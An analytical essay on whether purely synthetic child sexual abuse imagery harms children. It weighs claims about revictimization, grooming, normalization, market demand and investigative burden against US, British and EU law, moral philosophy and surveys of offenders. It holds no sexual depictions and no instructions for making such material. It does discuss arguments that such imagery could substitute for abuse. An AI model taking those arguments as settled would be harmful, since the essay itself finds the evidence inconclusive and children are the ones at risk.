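# Does purely synthetic child sexual abuse imagery cause harm? The arguments and the evidence

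## What purely synthetic imagery is and what the dispute is about

Purely synthetic child sexual abuse imagery is sexual imagery of children that is generated entirely by computer and depicts no identifiable real child. It is one kind of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Police and child-protection organisations now prefer the term CSAM to "child pornography", which older statutes use. Unlike a photograph of abuse, purely synthetic imagery does not record a crime against a particular child, and lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether it harms anyone. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) dates the question's new urgency to 2021 and 2022, when developers released image-generating models that anyone could download.

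### Three kinds of imagery

AI-generated CSAM comes in three kinds, which people often treat as one in public debate. Altered imagery is a photograph or video of a real child that someone has used software to make sexual. A generated likeness is a new picture of a real, identifiable child, such as a classmate, a young actor or a survivor whose abuse imagery already circulates. Purely synthetic imagery depicts children who do not exist. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from an international network of hotlines, likewise distinguishes fictional children, manipulated images of real children and sexualised images of identifiable children.

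The phrase "fully synthetic" blurs the division because writers use it to mean either that nobody edited a photograph or that the picture shows no real child. A generated likeness of a real child is fully synthetic only in the first sense. *Generative AI CSAM*, a policy statement by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting system for suspected child sexual exploitation, explains the phrase once as "not based on a real child's image" and once as imagery that "does not depict a specific child in danger". Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that victims suffer humiliation and anxiety "even when the material is entirely synthetic", but the victims they mean are the people shown in the pictures. A reader who takes "entirely synthetic" to mean that the pictures show nobody real will mistake this for evidence about such pictures.

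Reactions to a recent American ruling show how far apart people can be on this issue. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), that the Constitution bars a charge of possessing such imagery at home. Prosecutors had conceded that the pictures in the case depicted no actual child. Jankowicz (2026), in *When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims*, discussed the ruling alongside a lawsuit in which a survivor alleges that a company's AI model produces new images of her abuse, and objected that the court had seemingly ignored the harm at issue in the lawsuit. But the survivor's complaint is about imagery of herself, so a judge could rule for both her and the defendant in *Anderegg* without contradiction. The child-protection group PACT argued in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that even if no identifiable child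 appears, the software learned from existing images. That may well matter, but it concerns where the pictures come from, while the court was considering whom they show.

PACT correctly describes where these images come from. An image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures how words go with shapes, colours and textures, and uses what it has learned to compose something new. An image that shows no real child may therefore still depend on pictures of real children. These may be family snapshots or CSAM, which researchers found in one widely used collection. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a page from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, distinguishes between real children involved "directly within the images" and those involved "indirectly" through training data.

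Some laws depend on how an image looks instead. In Britain, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a generated image that is indistinguishable from a photograph counts as a photograph. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, an episode of Stanford's Moderated Content podcast, that US federal law has a similar clause alongside its provisions on real and altered images. She thinks the clause is constitutionally doubtful. A test of appearance does not establish whether a real child is in the image.

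### The claimed harms

A harm is direct if it comes from the imagery itself, because the imagery depicts a real child or was made using pictures of one. It is indirect if a child is harmed by what a viewer, offender, seller or overstretched investigator later does. Organisations that call purely synthetic imagery harmful usually make several claims of both kinds together, and each claim needs its own evidence.

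| Claim | Who suffers | Step that needs proof | If the imagery depicts no real child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revictimization: renewed harm to someone already abused | A survivor whose abuse imagery went into a model | That the model learned from it, and that the output harms a survivor it does not show | Survives only through training data |
| Use in grooming | A child whom an offender is approaching | That offenders show children such imagery, and gain something by it that other material would not give them | Survives |
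| Normalization and escalation | Children whom a viewer later abuses, or whose CSAM the viewer seeks out | That viewing weakens inhibitions, and that this leads to acts the viewer would not otherwise commit | Survives |
| Demand for CSAM of real children | Children whom offenders abuse to make new material | That synthetic imagery raises this demand on balance | Survives |
| Burden on detection | A child in present danger whom investigators reach late or never | That sorting real from synthetic takes time away from finding victims | Survives where the imagery looks real |

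The most vivid testimony is about revictimization, but most of it concerns imagery that isn't purely synthetic. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes survivors whose pictures offenders have used to make new ones. It also cites a 2017 Canadian survey in which nearly 70% of survivors of abuse imagery lived in constant fear that someone who had seen the pictures would recognise them. A purely synthetic picture shows no real person, so it cannot directly cause that fear. The remaining complaint is that the software learned from images of someone's abuse. Survivors may suffer from knowing this, which researchers could investigate. One may also hold that this use wrongs survivors even if they never learn of it, but that is a moral claim that no survey could settle. IWF's *No Loopholes* (2025), which argues against a "personal use" exception in EU law, discusses models that learn from abuse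 imagery and offenders who manipulate known victims' pictures in the same sentence, as though proof of one were proof of the other.

Offenders can use imagery for grooming, to win a child's trust and wear down resistance, whether or not the child pictured is real. The US Congress found in 1996 that the risk was "the same" with computer-generated children as with actual ones, and the judges in *Anderegg* cite that finding. But it was a finding by legislators, and it leaves open whether an offender without synthetic imagery would have used something else. Lists of harms, including NCMEC's, often place extortion beside grooming, but extortion belongs with altered imagery and generated likenesses because the offender typically threatens a child with a fabricated picture of that same child.

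The normalization argument needs evidence for two claims that are often treated as one. The first is that viewing changes a viewer's attitudes, and the second is that the changed attitudes lead to abuse or to CSAM of real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Some people may move from legal adult pornography to more extreme material as their tolerance grows. Others, who have a long-standing sexual interest in children but have held back out of conscience or fear of the law, may turn to synthetic imagery as a seemingly safe outlet, which may gradually erode their restraint. They concede that evidence directly linking beliefs that minimise harm to the risk of offending "is scant". The IWF is inconsistent on this point. Its summary says that AI-generated CSAM "increases the risk of contact offending", meaning abuse in person, but the chapter behind the summary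 says only that it "may increase the risk of escalation". The survey cited in that chapter was about viewing CSAM in general.

The claim about demand has a psychological version and an industrial one. *Abuse at scale*, from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), rejects the idea that synthetic material will displace real material and says the evidence suggests the opposite. It then says that synthetic material "has the potential to attract new offenders", but does not measure whether it does. Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* raised the industrial version in a separate opinion, saying that people who build models may want real CSAM for training. Whether that leads to new abuse depends on whether they seek new material or reuse what already circulates, and the judges said the record was too limited to tell.

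Of the harms in dispute, only the burden on detection does not depend on how the imagery affects its viewers. NCMEC's *Generative AI CSAM is CSAM* (2024) states that even pictures that show no real child strain police resources and impede the identification of victims. Google's partners have similarly told the company that the extra manual check can slow help to children in urgent need. Platforms do not always label the imagery they report as synthetic, partly, Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest, because they fear labelling a real child in danger as fictional. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from a British youth-justice centre, mentions a related problem in court, where offenders claim that genuine evidence of their abuse is computer-generated. These concerns apply to realistic imagery and hardly at all to cartoons. A ban would only partly address them. If all such imagery were illegal,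 prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the child in a picture exists, but investigators would still have to find out whether there was a child to rescue.

### The opposing claims

The simplest argument that purely synthetic imagery is harmless is that nobody is there to be harmed. *Schrödinger's Crime*, a thesis at Utrecht University, examines the imagery under the harm principle, roughly the view that the state should punish only conduct that harms others. It counts the absence of direct victims and the risk of overcriminalization among the difficulties for EU law. The argument holds only if the picture really depicts no one, which is hard to verify, and if training a model on pictures of real children does not itself wrong them. Even then, it rules out only direct harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that people go wrong by comparing a generated picture with a photographed rape,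 finding it the lesser evil, and concluding that it is harmless. That is a fair criticism, but the opposite error is also possible, because showing that purely synthetic imagery does some harm does not show that it does as much as CSAM of a real child.

Substitution is a bolder claim, because it holds that the imagery could prevent harm. If some people would use it in place of CSAM of real children, or in place of abuse, then children they would otherwise have harmed would benefit. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri explored this possibility before the present technology existed, and outright advocacy remains rare in peer-reviewed work. Substitution has to be proved, because a person may just as well use synthetic imagery in addition to CSAM of real children or abuse. IWF says that no evidence supports the imagery as an effective way of reducing harm. Escalation and substitution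 are rival answers to the question of what viewers do next, but both may be true of different people, so a case study of either would not settle which is more common. Ó Ciardha and colleagues are hostile to the substitution argument, but they leave room for a carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from what now circulates and not built from representations of real children, that might help certain individuals to live without offending.

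Free expression objections concern artists, journalists and anyone else whose lawful work a broad ban might catch. NCMEC itself reports the worry that prohibitions will be overbroad. On Moderated Content, Pfefferkorn gives the example of a journalistic image of child abuse in a war zone, which might have serious value and so fall outside the US definition of obscenity. She also worries that heavier reliance on obscenity law could revive regressive social norms. These critics also need evidence that a given law would cover such work or deter people from making it. A narrowly drafted ban on realistic imagery might do very little of either.

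### Who has to prove what

NCMEC holds that AI-generated CSAM, whether partially or fully synthetic, is harmful and should fall under "the same prohibitions on production, possession, and distribution as non-synthetic CSAM". IWF likewise opposes any exception for personal use. Ó Ciardha, a researcher at the University of Kent, wrote with a former head of child safety at Google and a vice president of the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. They go further and place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI-generated CSAM is "harmless or less harmful", which they consider an extraordinary claim that "demands extraordinary evidence".

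The other side holds that the state must prove harm before it punishes, and American case law supports this view. In 2002 the Supreme Court asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between computer-generated imagery and the abuse of children. The judges in *Anderegg* found that the government had only restated its old arguments. They also looked at some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive.

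Because the research is inconclusive, the outcome of the dispute depends on who bears the burden of proof. The state loses if it has to prove harm, and defenders of the imagery lose if they have to prove harmlessness, even if both sides accept the same findings. This partly explains why new studies change so few people's minds.

The burden of proof need not be the same for every decision. A company that removes a picture takes very little from anyone, so it may reasonably act on a suspicion of harm. A clinician who proposed to give synthetic material to patients would have to show that it was safe. The case for demanding proof from the state is strongest when the penalty for private possession is prison, which is a much more serious step. The burden also depends on whether the claim is that the imagery is harmless or only that it is less harmful. The first is a large claim, since it denies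 every row of the table. The second is modest for purely synthetic imagery, whose making requires no new abuse, and it looks extraordinary mainly when the term "AI CSAM" also includes altered pictures of real children.

European legislators have largely settled the matter in law. British law already covers generated images, realistic or not. In the EU, where the legality of possession has been unclear in some member states, The Parliament Magazine's *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* welcomes a revised directive that will make AI-generated CSAM illegal throughout the union. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the directive in June 2026, but INHOPE notes that it still awaited formal adoption as of early December.

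## Arguments from law and moral philosophy

The matter is less settled in the United States than in Europe because the First Amendment requires the government to justify punishing any kind of expression. The Supreme Court has accepted a justification for banning CSAM, but that justification is based on protecting the children used to make the material. Whether it also covers purely synthetic imagery is an open question.

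### How the US ban came to depend on a real child

The US Constitution does not protect two categories of sexual imagery, obscenity and CSAM. Courts have used a three-part test for obscenity since *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A work can be obscene even if nobody was hurt in making it. CSAM is unprotected for different reasons, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*.

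In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot make it a crime merely to possess obscene material at home. It overturned the conviction of a man who had three reels of obscene film there, and rejected Georgia's argument that the state could control what he read or watched in private to protect his mind from the effects of obscenity. Later decisions held that this right does not extend to buying, importing or transporting obscene material, even for private use.

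In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states could ban the sale of CSAM whether or not it met the legal test for obscenity. It reasoned that a picture of abuse is a permanent record that hurts the child again as it circulates, and that the trade gives people a financial motive to abuse children. It also thought the value of such pictures "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis".

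*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Ohio argued that *Ferber* had driven much of the market underground, so targeting production and distribution was no longer enough (opinion at FindLaw). The Court agreed that punishing possession might reduce demand. It distinguished *Stanley* because Ohio was protecting victims and had no "paternalistic interest in regulating Osborne's mind". It added that offenders seemed to use such pictures to seduce other children. That last point would hold even if the child in the picture did not exist, and the government later tried to build on it.

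### The government's four arguments in 2002

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not it was obscene. A trade association for the adult-film industry challenged the law, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck the provision down. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, points to the danger for serious films about young people, such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. According to Corn-Revere's *Cyberspace Cases Force Court to Reexamine Basic Assumptions of Obscenity*, the Court treated the law as a "textbook example" of an overbroad statute.

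In its briefs, the government relied on four indirect harms and did not claim that the imagery directly harmed anyone (Wilder, 2024, *Virtual Vice*).

The government argued that offenders could use the imagery to seduce children. The Court did not dispute this but objected to the remedy, since the government may not deny adults lawful speech merely because a child might come across it. The state can instead use a narrower law that targets the harmful act by punishing adults who show such pictures to children.

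The government also argued that the imagery whets offenders' appetites and encourages them to abuse children. The Court found "no more than a remote connection" between the speech and any resulting abuse, and held that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech. The Court left room for proof of a stronger link, so this answer depends on the evidence.

The market argument was that banning synthetic imagery would help eliminate the trade in real material. The Court found this implausible, reasoning that if the two were interchangeable, synthetic imagery would drive out the real, since few producers would risk prison for abusing children when they could use a computer instead. This prediction about buyers and sellers may be wrong.

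Lastly, the government feared that it could no longer convict people for real material if defendants could say that it was computer-generated. The Court answered that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Better software does not weaken that principle, but it does make real material harder to prosecute under it. Two justices anticipated this problem. Clarence Thomas agreed with the result because the government had not shown that any defendant had escaped conviction in this way, but he thought that if technology ever did thwart prosecutions, the state might have a compelling interest in banning "some narrow category" of lawful speech. Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, warned that enforcement would soon become nearly impossible. She would have upheld the ban for computer-generated images virtually indistinguishable from images of real children.

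### The 2003 statute and *Anderegg*

Congress responded in 2003 with a law that relied on obscenity instead. It covers a visual depiction "of any kind", including a drawing, that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. Under the text in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), the minor need not "actually exist". A second branch drops most of the obscenity test and covers certain graphic images if they lack serious value. A federal trial court in Iowa held that branch overbroad in 2008.

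Congress had avoided a conflict with *Ashcroft* by relying on obscenity, but this created a conflict with *Stanley*. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered that conflict in *United States v. Steven Anderegg*. Prosecutors charged Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, under the 2003 statute with producing, distributing and possessing obscene generated imagery, and with transferring it to a minor under sixteen. Because they conceded that the images showed no actual child, *Osborne* did not directly apply. The trial judge dismissed the possession count before trial, and the appeals court affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026.

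In *Anderegg*, the government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the defendant's computer and software had crossed state lines, which made the case about commerce. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults, but the 1969 decision depended on where the material was, not on what it showed. Because *Stanley* allows "compelling reasons" to override the right, the government also cited grooming, normalization, the market and the difficulty of prosecution. The Supreme Court had rejected all four reasons in 2002, and a lower court cannot overrule it.

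The court dismissed only the possession count, because prosecutors had conceded that they would rely solely on possession at home for that count. The production, distribution and transfer charges remain. The ruling applies only to the facts of this case, so it does not strike down the statute.

| Imagery | Distribution | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM of a real child | Punishable, obscene or not (*Ferber*) | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
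| Purely synthetic and obscene | Punishable (2003 statute) | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*), unsettled elsewhere |
| Purely synthetic and not obscene | Protected (*Ashcroft*) | Protected (*Ashcroft*) |

Someone who generates an obscene image at home and shows it to nobody has a right to keep it, at least in three states, but may still go to prison for making it. The appeals court did not have to resolve this conflict, because the production count was not before it. If that count stands, the right to possess will mean little to people who generate their own imagery. If courts strike such charges down, *Stanley* will protect far more conduct than it did when studios made obscene films.

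Other courts need not follow the Seventh Circuit. In an Ohio case described in the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, a trial court rejected a First Amendment challenge to charges of receiving and possessing obscene AI-generated material, and a jury convicted the defendant of those charges and of offences involving real CSAM. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of a man convicted under the same statute over a hand-drawn cartoon. The ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review *Anderegg* was 23 November 2026, though an extension or a request for rehearing would move it.

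### Whether the Supreme Court should change the rule

Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion in *Anderegg*, also wrote a concurrence, joined by one colleague, asking the Supreme Court for new guidance. Lee's first reason is that the situation Thomas and O'Connor foresaw may now exist, with images that people can hardly tell from photographs and a growing burden on investigators. The second is that real CSAM may be in demand as training material, which would revive the concern in *Osborne*.

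Commentators have supported this request. Lyons (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the *Ashcroft* court could not have imagined synthetic imagery at this scale, which at least "warrants reconsideration of the rationales". Calvert (2026), also at the institute, argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Court should clarify both obscenity and child pornography law. PACT calls the 2002 decision "dial-up-era jurisprudence". Wilder goes furthest, contending that the harms the Court once thought remote are now intrinsically related to the sexual abuse of children.

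The technology has changed since 2002, but the change affects the four answers given that year unequally. Realism matters a great deal to the difficulty of prosecution. It matters somewhat to seduction, if a lifelike picture persuades a child better than a cartoon would. It is not evidence that viewing leads to abuse.

The case for keeping the *Stanley* rule is mostly about what else could change if it were abandoned. The Center for Online Safety and Liberty's *COSL files an anti-thoughtcrime amicus brief* (2025) describes the group's brief in *Anderegg*, which argued that punishing private production comes close to punishing thought. The group fears that legislators will stretch "obscenity" to cover whatever they dislike. It cites a 2025 Texas law that makes it a felony to possess obscene material that appears to depict a minor, including drawings, and a Michigan bill that would have covered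 depictions of transgender people. Malcolm (2025), also from the group, adds that pursuing fictional material has diverted resources from prosecuting real CSAM. In 2024 California legislators wrote the obscenity test into a possession ban, and Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* objected that the ban still conflicted with *Stanley*.

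The strength of these objections depends on which precedent the Court would alter. If it removed *Stanley*'s protection from every obscene depiction of a minor, privately held cartoons and written fantasy would lose protection too, and the group's fears would be reasonable. Thomas's narrow category would reach only images that pass for photographs, so novelists and comic artists would have little to fear. The Michigan bill is weak evidence against such a limited change. But even the limited change would abandon the principle that lawful speech does not lose protection by resembling unlawful speech, and a government could cite the exception to justify restricting other convincing fakes.

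### Does a cheap substitute shrink the market?

The Court's reasoning about the market is sound if synthetic imagery is a perfect substitute for real material. If buyers do not care whether the child is real, and synthetic imagery is cheaper and safer to obtain, demand for real material falls, and so does the reward for producing it. Economists would expect the same of any two goods that serve the same purpose.

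Some buyers, however, may care a great deal whether the material is real, and for them synthetic imagery is a poor substitute. If they cannot tell the two apart, they may refuse to pay extra for material advertised as real, which would reduce sellers' income, or they may demand proof that it is real, which could make things worse for the child. Lower prices may also do little to prevent abuse. Many offenders who record abuse do not do so for money, and a falling price will not stop someone who would have abused the child anyway.

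A cheap substitute can enlarge the market for the original. Synthetic imagery may draw in newcomers, some of whom go on to want real material. It may also make sellers more willing to supply real pictures, because those that pass as synthetic are less risky to sell. Whether total use of real material rises or falls depends on the size of these effects. Suppose that 1,000 people use CSAM of real children, and that synthetic imagery leads them to cut their use by a tenth. That reduces use by as much as if 100 of them had stopped. If synthetic imagery also attracts 2,000 newcomers, the reduction disappears once one in twenty of them takes up real material at the usual rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. In 2017 the economist Frederick Chen modelled synthetic rhino horn as a remedy for poaching and found that its effect depended on how close a substitute it was and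 how competitive its makers were.

If the makers of models want real material to train on, CSAM is an ingredient of synthetic imagery as well as a competitor to it, and growth in synthetic imagery could raise demand for CSAM. This effect is limited because files can be copied endlessly, so a builder who reuses old material gives nobody a reason to abuse another child. Training is also largely done once, and a finished model can produce any number of images, so demand for training material need not grow with the number of viewers. The danger is greatest where builders compete to improve their models and will pay or trade for new material. Possessing that material is already a crime under *Osborne*. A ban on the finished images would add to that mainly by discouraging the users for whom builders work.

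### Blame without a victim

In a 2018 chapter on paedophilia and computer-generated child pornography, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri argue that a sexual preference for children is a misfortune and not a fault, because people do not choose it. They consider acting on it with a child gravely wrong because of the harm, or risk of harm, to the child. Computer-generated imagery can be made without any child, so they argue that using it may be blameless. If it also gave some people an outlet that kept them from abusing children, they argue, there would be a moral reason to allow it.

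Using the imagery could be blameless even if it prevented no abuse. But if it raised the risk of abuse, both the claim that its use is blameless and the claim that it prevents abuse would be in doubt, since Moen and Sterri condemn sexual contact with children because of the risk to them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues draw on psychology to suggest that the imagery can erode restraint and reinforce sexual scripts, which are learned expectations of how sexual encounters go. They also cite lawless space theory, which holds that people are more likely to offend in online settings where they feel anonymous and expect no enforcement. On this view, a private outlet is also a place to practise unobserved. The mechanism is plausible, but that does not show how many users it affects. The same objection applies to Moen and Sterri's claim that the imagery serves as an outlet.

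Other philosophers raise objections that would hold even if no viewer ever abused a child. Neil Levy argued in 2002, soon after *Ashcroft*, that the evidence of harm to children was weak, and he objected to the imagery mainly because it sexualises inequality. In his view, sex ought to be between equals, and a child cannot be an adult's equal. He thought that making such a relation arousing helps to keep women subordinate, as he believed much mainstream pornography does.

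The argument explains why the imagery might be wrong even if every child in it is fictional, but the harm it identifies is to women's standing, which is only distantly connected to the imagery. That claim needs its own evidence, and it is hard to see how an image that one person views in secret could have much effect on women's standing. The argument also condemns much lawful adult pornography. Levy would accept that, but legislators who want a special rule for depictions of children may not. In 1985 the Seventh Circuit, which later decided *Anderegg*, struck down an Indianapolis ordinance that banned pornography on similar grounds, defining it as the subordination of women.

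In 2009 Morgan Luck described what he called the gamer's dilemma. Most people see nothing wrong with killing a character in a video game, yet would be appalled by a game in which the player molests a child. Neither act has a victim, so anyone who holds both views needs to explain the difference. Christopher Bartel used Levy's explanation that the game involving molestation contains child pornography, which sexualises inequality, while the game involving killing does not. Stephanie Patridge based her explanation on the social meaning of images. She argued that some images are so closely connected to real injustice that a decent person cannot enjoy them as mere fiction, and that someone who does enjoy them shows a failure of sensitivity.

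Patridge's account probably comes closest to what most people feel about the imagery. But it identifies a fault in the viewer's character, which is a weak reason for prison if the state may punish only harm to others. Obscenity law is the exception to that principle because it lets a community punish what it finds degrading without identifying a victim, though in the United States *Stanley* protects private possession of obscene material at home.

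### Bans without a real child in Britain and the EU

British law contains no such barrier. Since 1994 it has treated lifelike generated images, which it calls "pseudo-photographs", as photographs. Parliament went further in 2009 and made it an offence to possess non-photographic pornographic images of children that are grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The government had admitted in its 2007 consultation that it knew of no research linking such images to offences against children. It relied on the view of police and child-welfare groups that the images legitimise and reinforce harmful attitudes. Both provisions are in force.

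The Council of Europe gave similar reasons for its 2001 convention on cybercrime, which asks states to criminalise realistic images even where no real child is involved. According to the convention's official commentary, such an image may harm no child depicted in it, but people might use it to seduce children and it may form part of a subculture favouring abuse. The US Supreme Court rejected much the same reasoning five months later, and the United States joined the convention only with a reservation giving its own Constitution priority.

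The EU's 2011 directive also covers realistic images of children who do not exist. Member states may exempt a person who makes such images solely for private use, if there is no risk of dissemination and no pornographic material showing a real child was used to make them. The drafters wrote the last condition long before anyone trained an image model on CSAM. To know whether an image made with a model today meets it, a user would have to know what the developer put in the training data, which few users could find out. The directive remains in force until the EU formally adopts its revision.

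## Experiments, population data and surveys of viewers

British and European legislators banned the imagery without proof that it changes what viewers do, while the US Supreme Court demanded such proof. A trial could supply it by randomly assigning people either to view purely synthetic imagery or to a comparison group that does not, then counting how many in each group later sought CSAM of real children or abused a child. Nobody has run such a trial. In most countries, researchers who made or showed the imagery would risk prosecution. Even where the law allowed the trial, an ethics committee could hardly approve it, because the children at risk would be outside the trial and could not consent, and the trial could give an answer only if some participants later offended.

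Researchers have therefore had to infer the effects from other material. When Malamuth and Huppin wrote *Drawing the Line on Virtual Child Pornography* (2007), they knew of no research on the use or effects of virtual material. They assumed that findings about CSAM of real children would apply to it, because the government said it was targeting only imagery that a consumer could not tell from real CSAM. That assumption is fair for viewers who mistake a synthetic picture for a photograph, but weaker for those who know the picture is synthetic and chose it because no child was hurt, since they may have been more restrained to begin with.

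### Legal pornography as a stand-in

The closest experiment used legal material. In *The effects of exposure to virtual child pornography on viewer cognitions*, Paul and Linz (2008) showed some participants pornography with adult performers who looked under age, and others pornography with older-looking performers. Participants then saw neutral pictures of girls and had to recognise words, some of them sexual, as fast as they could. People recognise a word faster when they already have something related in mind. Participants who had watched the young-looking performers recognised sexual words faster after a picture of a girl, and responses were slower the older the performers had looked.

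This supports the first step of the normalization argument, that viewing changes something in the viewer. Because the experimenters decided who saw what, the result does not simply reflect participants' existing tastes. But people can associate two ideas more quickly without approving of the link or wanting to act on it. Paul and Linz also expected participants who had seen the young-looking performers to think such pornography more common and more popular, but found the opposite. The association result may carry over to photorealistic synthetic imagery, which also looks like a real person, but there is little reason to extend it to cartoons.

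Escalation is harder to study in a laboratory because it happens over months or years. De Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, tried to detect it with a single survey of 228 men aged 18 to 35. For each category of pornography, they multiplied how often a man watched it by how little it aroused him. They treated a high score as a sign of escalation, on the theory that men who have grown used to milder material keep searching beyond what excites them. On this scale, a man who watched a category all the time without being aroused would score 16, the maximum, while a man who had moved on to extreme material and found it very arousing would score zero, even though he fits the escalation argument. De Roos and Willkomm acknowledge that curiosity could produce the same pattern, and that a definitive test would have to follow people over time.

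### The Czech Republic after 1989

People who believe in substitution often cite *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (2011), by Milton Diamond, Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss. The communist government had banned pornography. After it fell in 1989, pornography became widely available, and possessing CSAM remained legal until 2007. The study compared crime figures from before and after the change. Reported rapes did not rise, and reported sexual abuse of children fell considerably. Diamond and his co-authors did not endorse using real children to make such material, but suggested that artificially produced material might serve a purpose.

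A natural experiment of this kind can isolate a cause if little else changes at the same time, or if there is a similar place without the change to compare. Czechs got a new government, a new economy and a different relationship with the police within a few years. Any of these could have altered how much abuse took place or how much of it people reported. Adult pornography also became legal, so even if pornography did reduce abuse, researchers cannot tell from the figures which kind did so. They also cannot tell from national totals whether the people who stopped abusing children, or never started, were the ones looking at CSAM.

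American states could punish possession of CSAM at home from 1990, and the researchers David Finkelhor and Lisa Jones found that substantiated cases of child sexual abuse fell by more than half between 1992 and 2010. If abuse declined under opposite policies, the Czech decline is weak evidence for either policy. The Czech decline does count against the simplest version of the escalation argument, which predicts a visible surge in reported abuse wherever such material is freely available.

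The EU's revised directive may offer another natural experiment if member states implement it on different dates. But the imagery crosses borders easily, so the date of a law may have little to do with when people gain or lose access. A new law also changes what police look for.

### People who use fictional material

The figures most favourable to substitution come from a conference poster by psychologists at Carleton University. Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin (2025), in *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same*, analysed anonymous answers from 2,949 users of a darknet forum for people attracted to children. About 40% said they viewed only fictional material, which included AI-generated and animated content. Nearly all the rest viewed both fictional material and CSAM of real children. Of the fictional-only group, 0.5% reported sexual contact with a child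 offline, compared with 7.9% of the mixed group. For sexual conversations with a child online, the figures were 0.7% and 11.9%.

The survey does not establish that fictional material keeps people from offending, because it grouped people by what they had already done. Anyone who started with fictional material and moved on to CSAM of real children would be counted in the mixed group, along with any abuse they had committed. The comparison could therefore look much the same whether fictional material restrained its users or led many of them to CSAM of real children. This is a selection effect, meaning that the difference between the groups may come from who ends up in each one and not from what they view.

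Members of the mixed group also held attitudes more supportive of offending, were more sexually preoccupied and more often knew someone who possessed CSAM of real children. These differences remained after Samithamby and colleagues adjusted for the other risk factors they measured. Some members of the fictional-only group also reported an inclination to offend. On a five-point scale, 21% placed themselves above the lowest point for sexual contact with a child, and 42% did so for viewing pornography of a real child. Only 12 people on the forum viewed CSAM of real children and no fictional material. Most CSAM users there evidently viewed fictional material in addition to CSAM and not as a complete replacement, though some may have used less CSAM because of it.

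In *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, Lievesley and Harper (2026) surveyed 265 people attracted to children in one study and 733 in another. In the larger study, use of fictional material depicting children was associated with greater willingness to offend, but not once the analysis included other factors. Willingness was lower among people who were more sexually satisfied and higher among those with permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children.

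How reassuring this is depends on what causes what. If fictional material makes attitudes more permissive, as proponents of the normalization argument claim, an analysis that holds attitudes constant removes the effect it ought to measure. If the material makes people more satisfied, holding satisfaction constant hides a benefit. Willingness is also only a rough guide to conduct, because many people who are willing never act and some people act despite having denied any willingness.

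In an earlier review, *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (2023), Lievesley, Harper and colleagues found very little data on the subject. Some of the closest studies were surveys of people who own childlike sex dolls. Owners expressed less inclination to abuse children, and were less sexually preoccupied, than non-owners who were also attracted to children. The reviewers thought this might be a cathartic effect, in which an outlet reduces the urge to act. People who buy dolls might also have differed from non-owners before they bought one.

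Lievesley and colleagues note that "fictional sexual material" has no accepted definition, and they apply the term to material ranging from written stories to dolls. Their findings are therefore hard to apply to photorealistic imagery, which can leave a viewer unsure whether the child is real in a way that a story does not. The Carleton poster is closer because it includes AI-generated imagery, but it pools that imagery with animation, so it doesn't show whether the two have the same kind of user.

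Studies of known offenders report much more worrying results, partly because of how they find their subjects. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Christensen and Vickery, 2023) examined 25 newspaper articles about 26 people caught with cartoons, stories, altered pictures and other virtual material. All but seven of the cases also involved CSAM of real children. But police who search a home for CSAM will also find any cartoons there, and they have little reason to search the home of someone who owns only cartoons.

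### People who view CSAM of real children

Researchers know much more about users of CSAM of real children. *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,546 responses to an anonymous survey offered to people who had just searched for CSAM on the dark web. Of the respondents, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing, and 58% said they had at least occasionally feared that viewing might lead to sexual acts against a child or someone else. Among daily viewers, 61% said they had sought contact, compared with 23% of occasional viewers.

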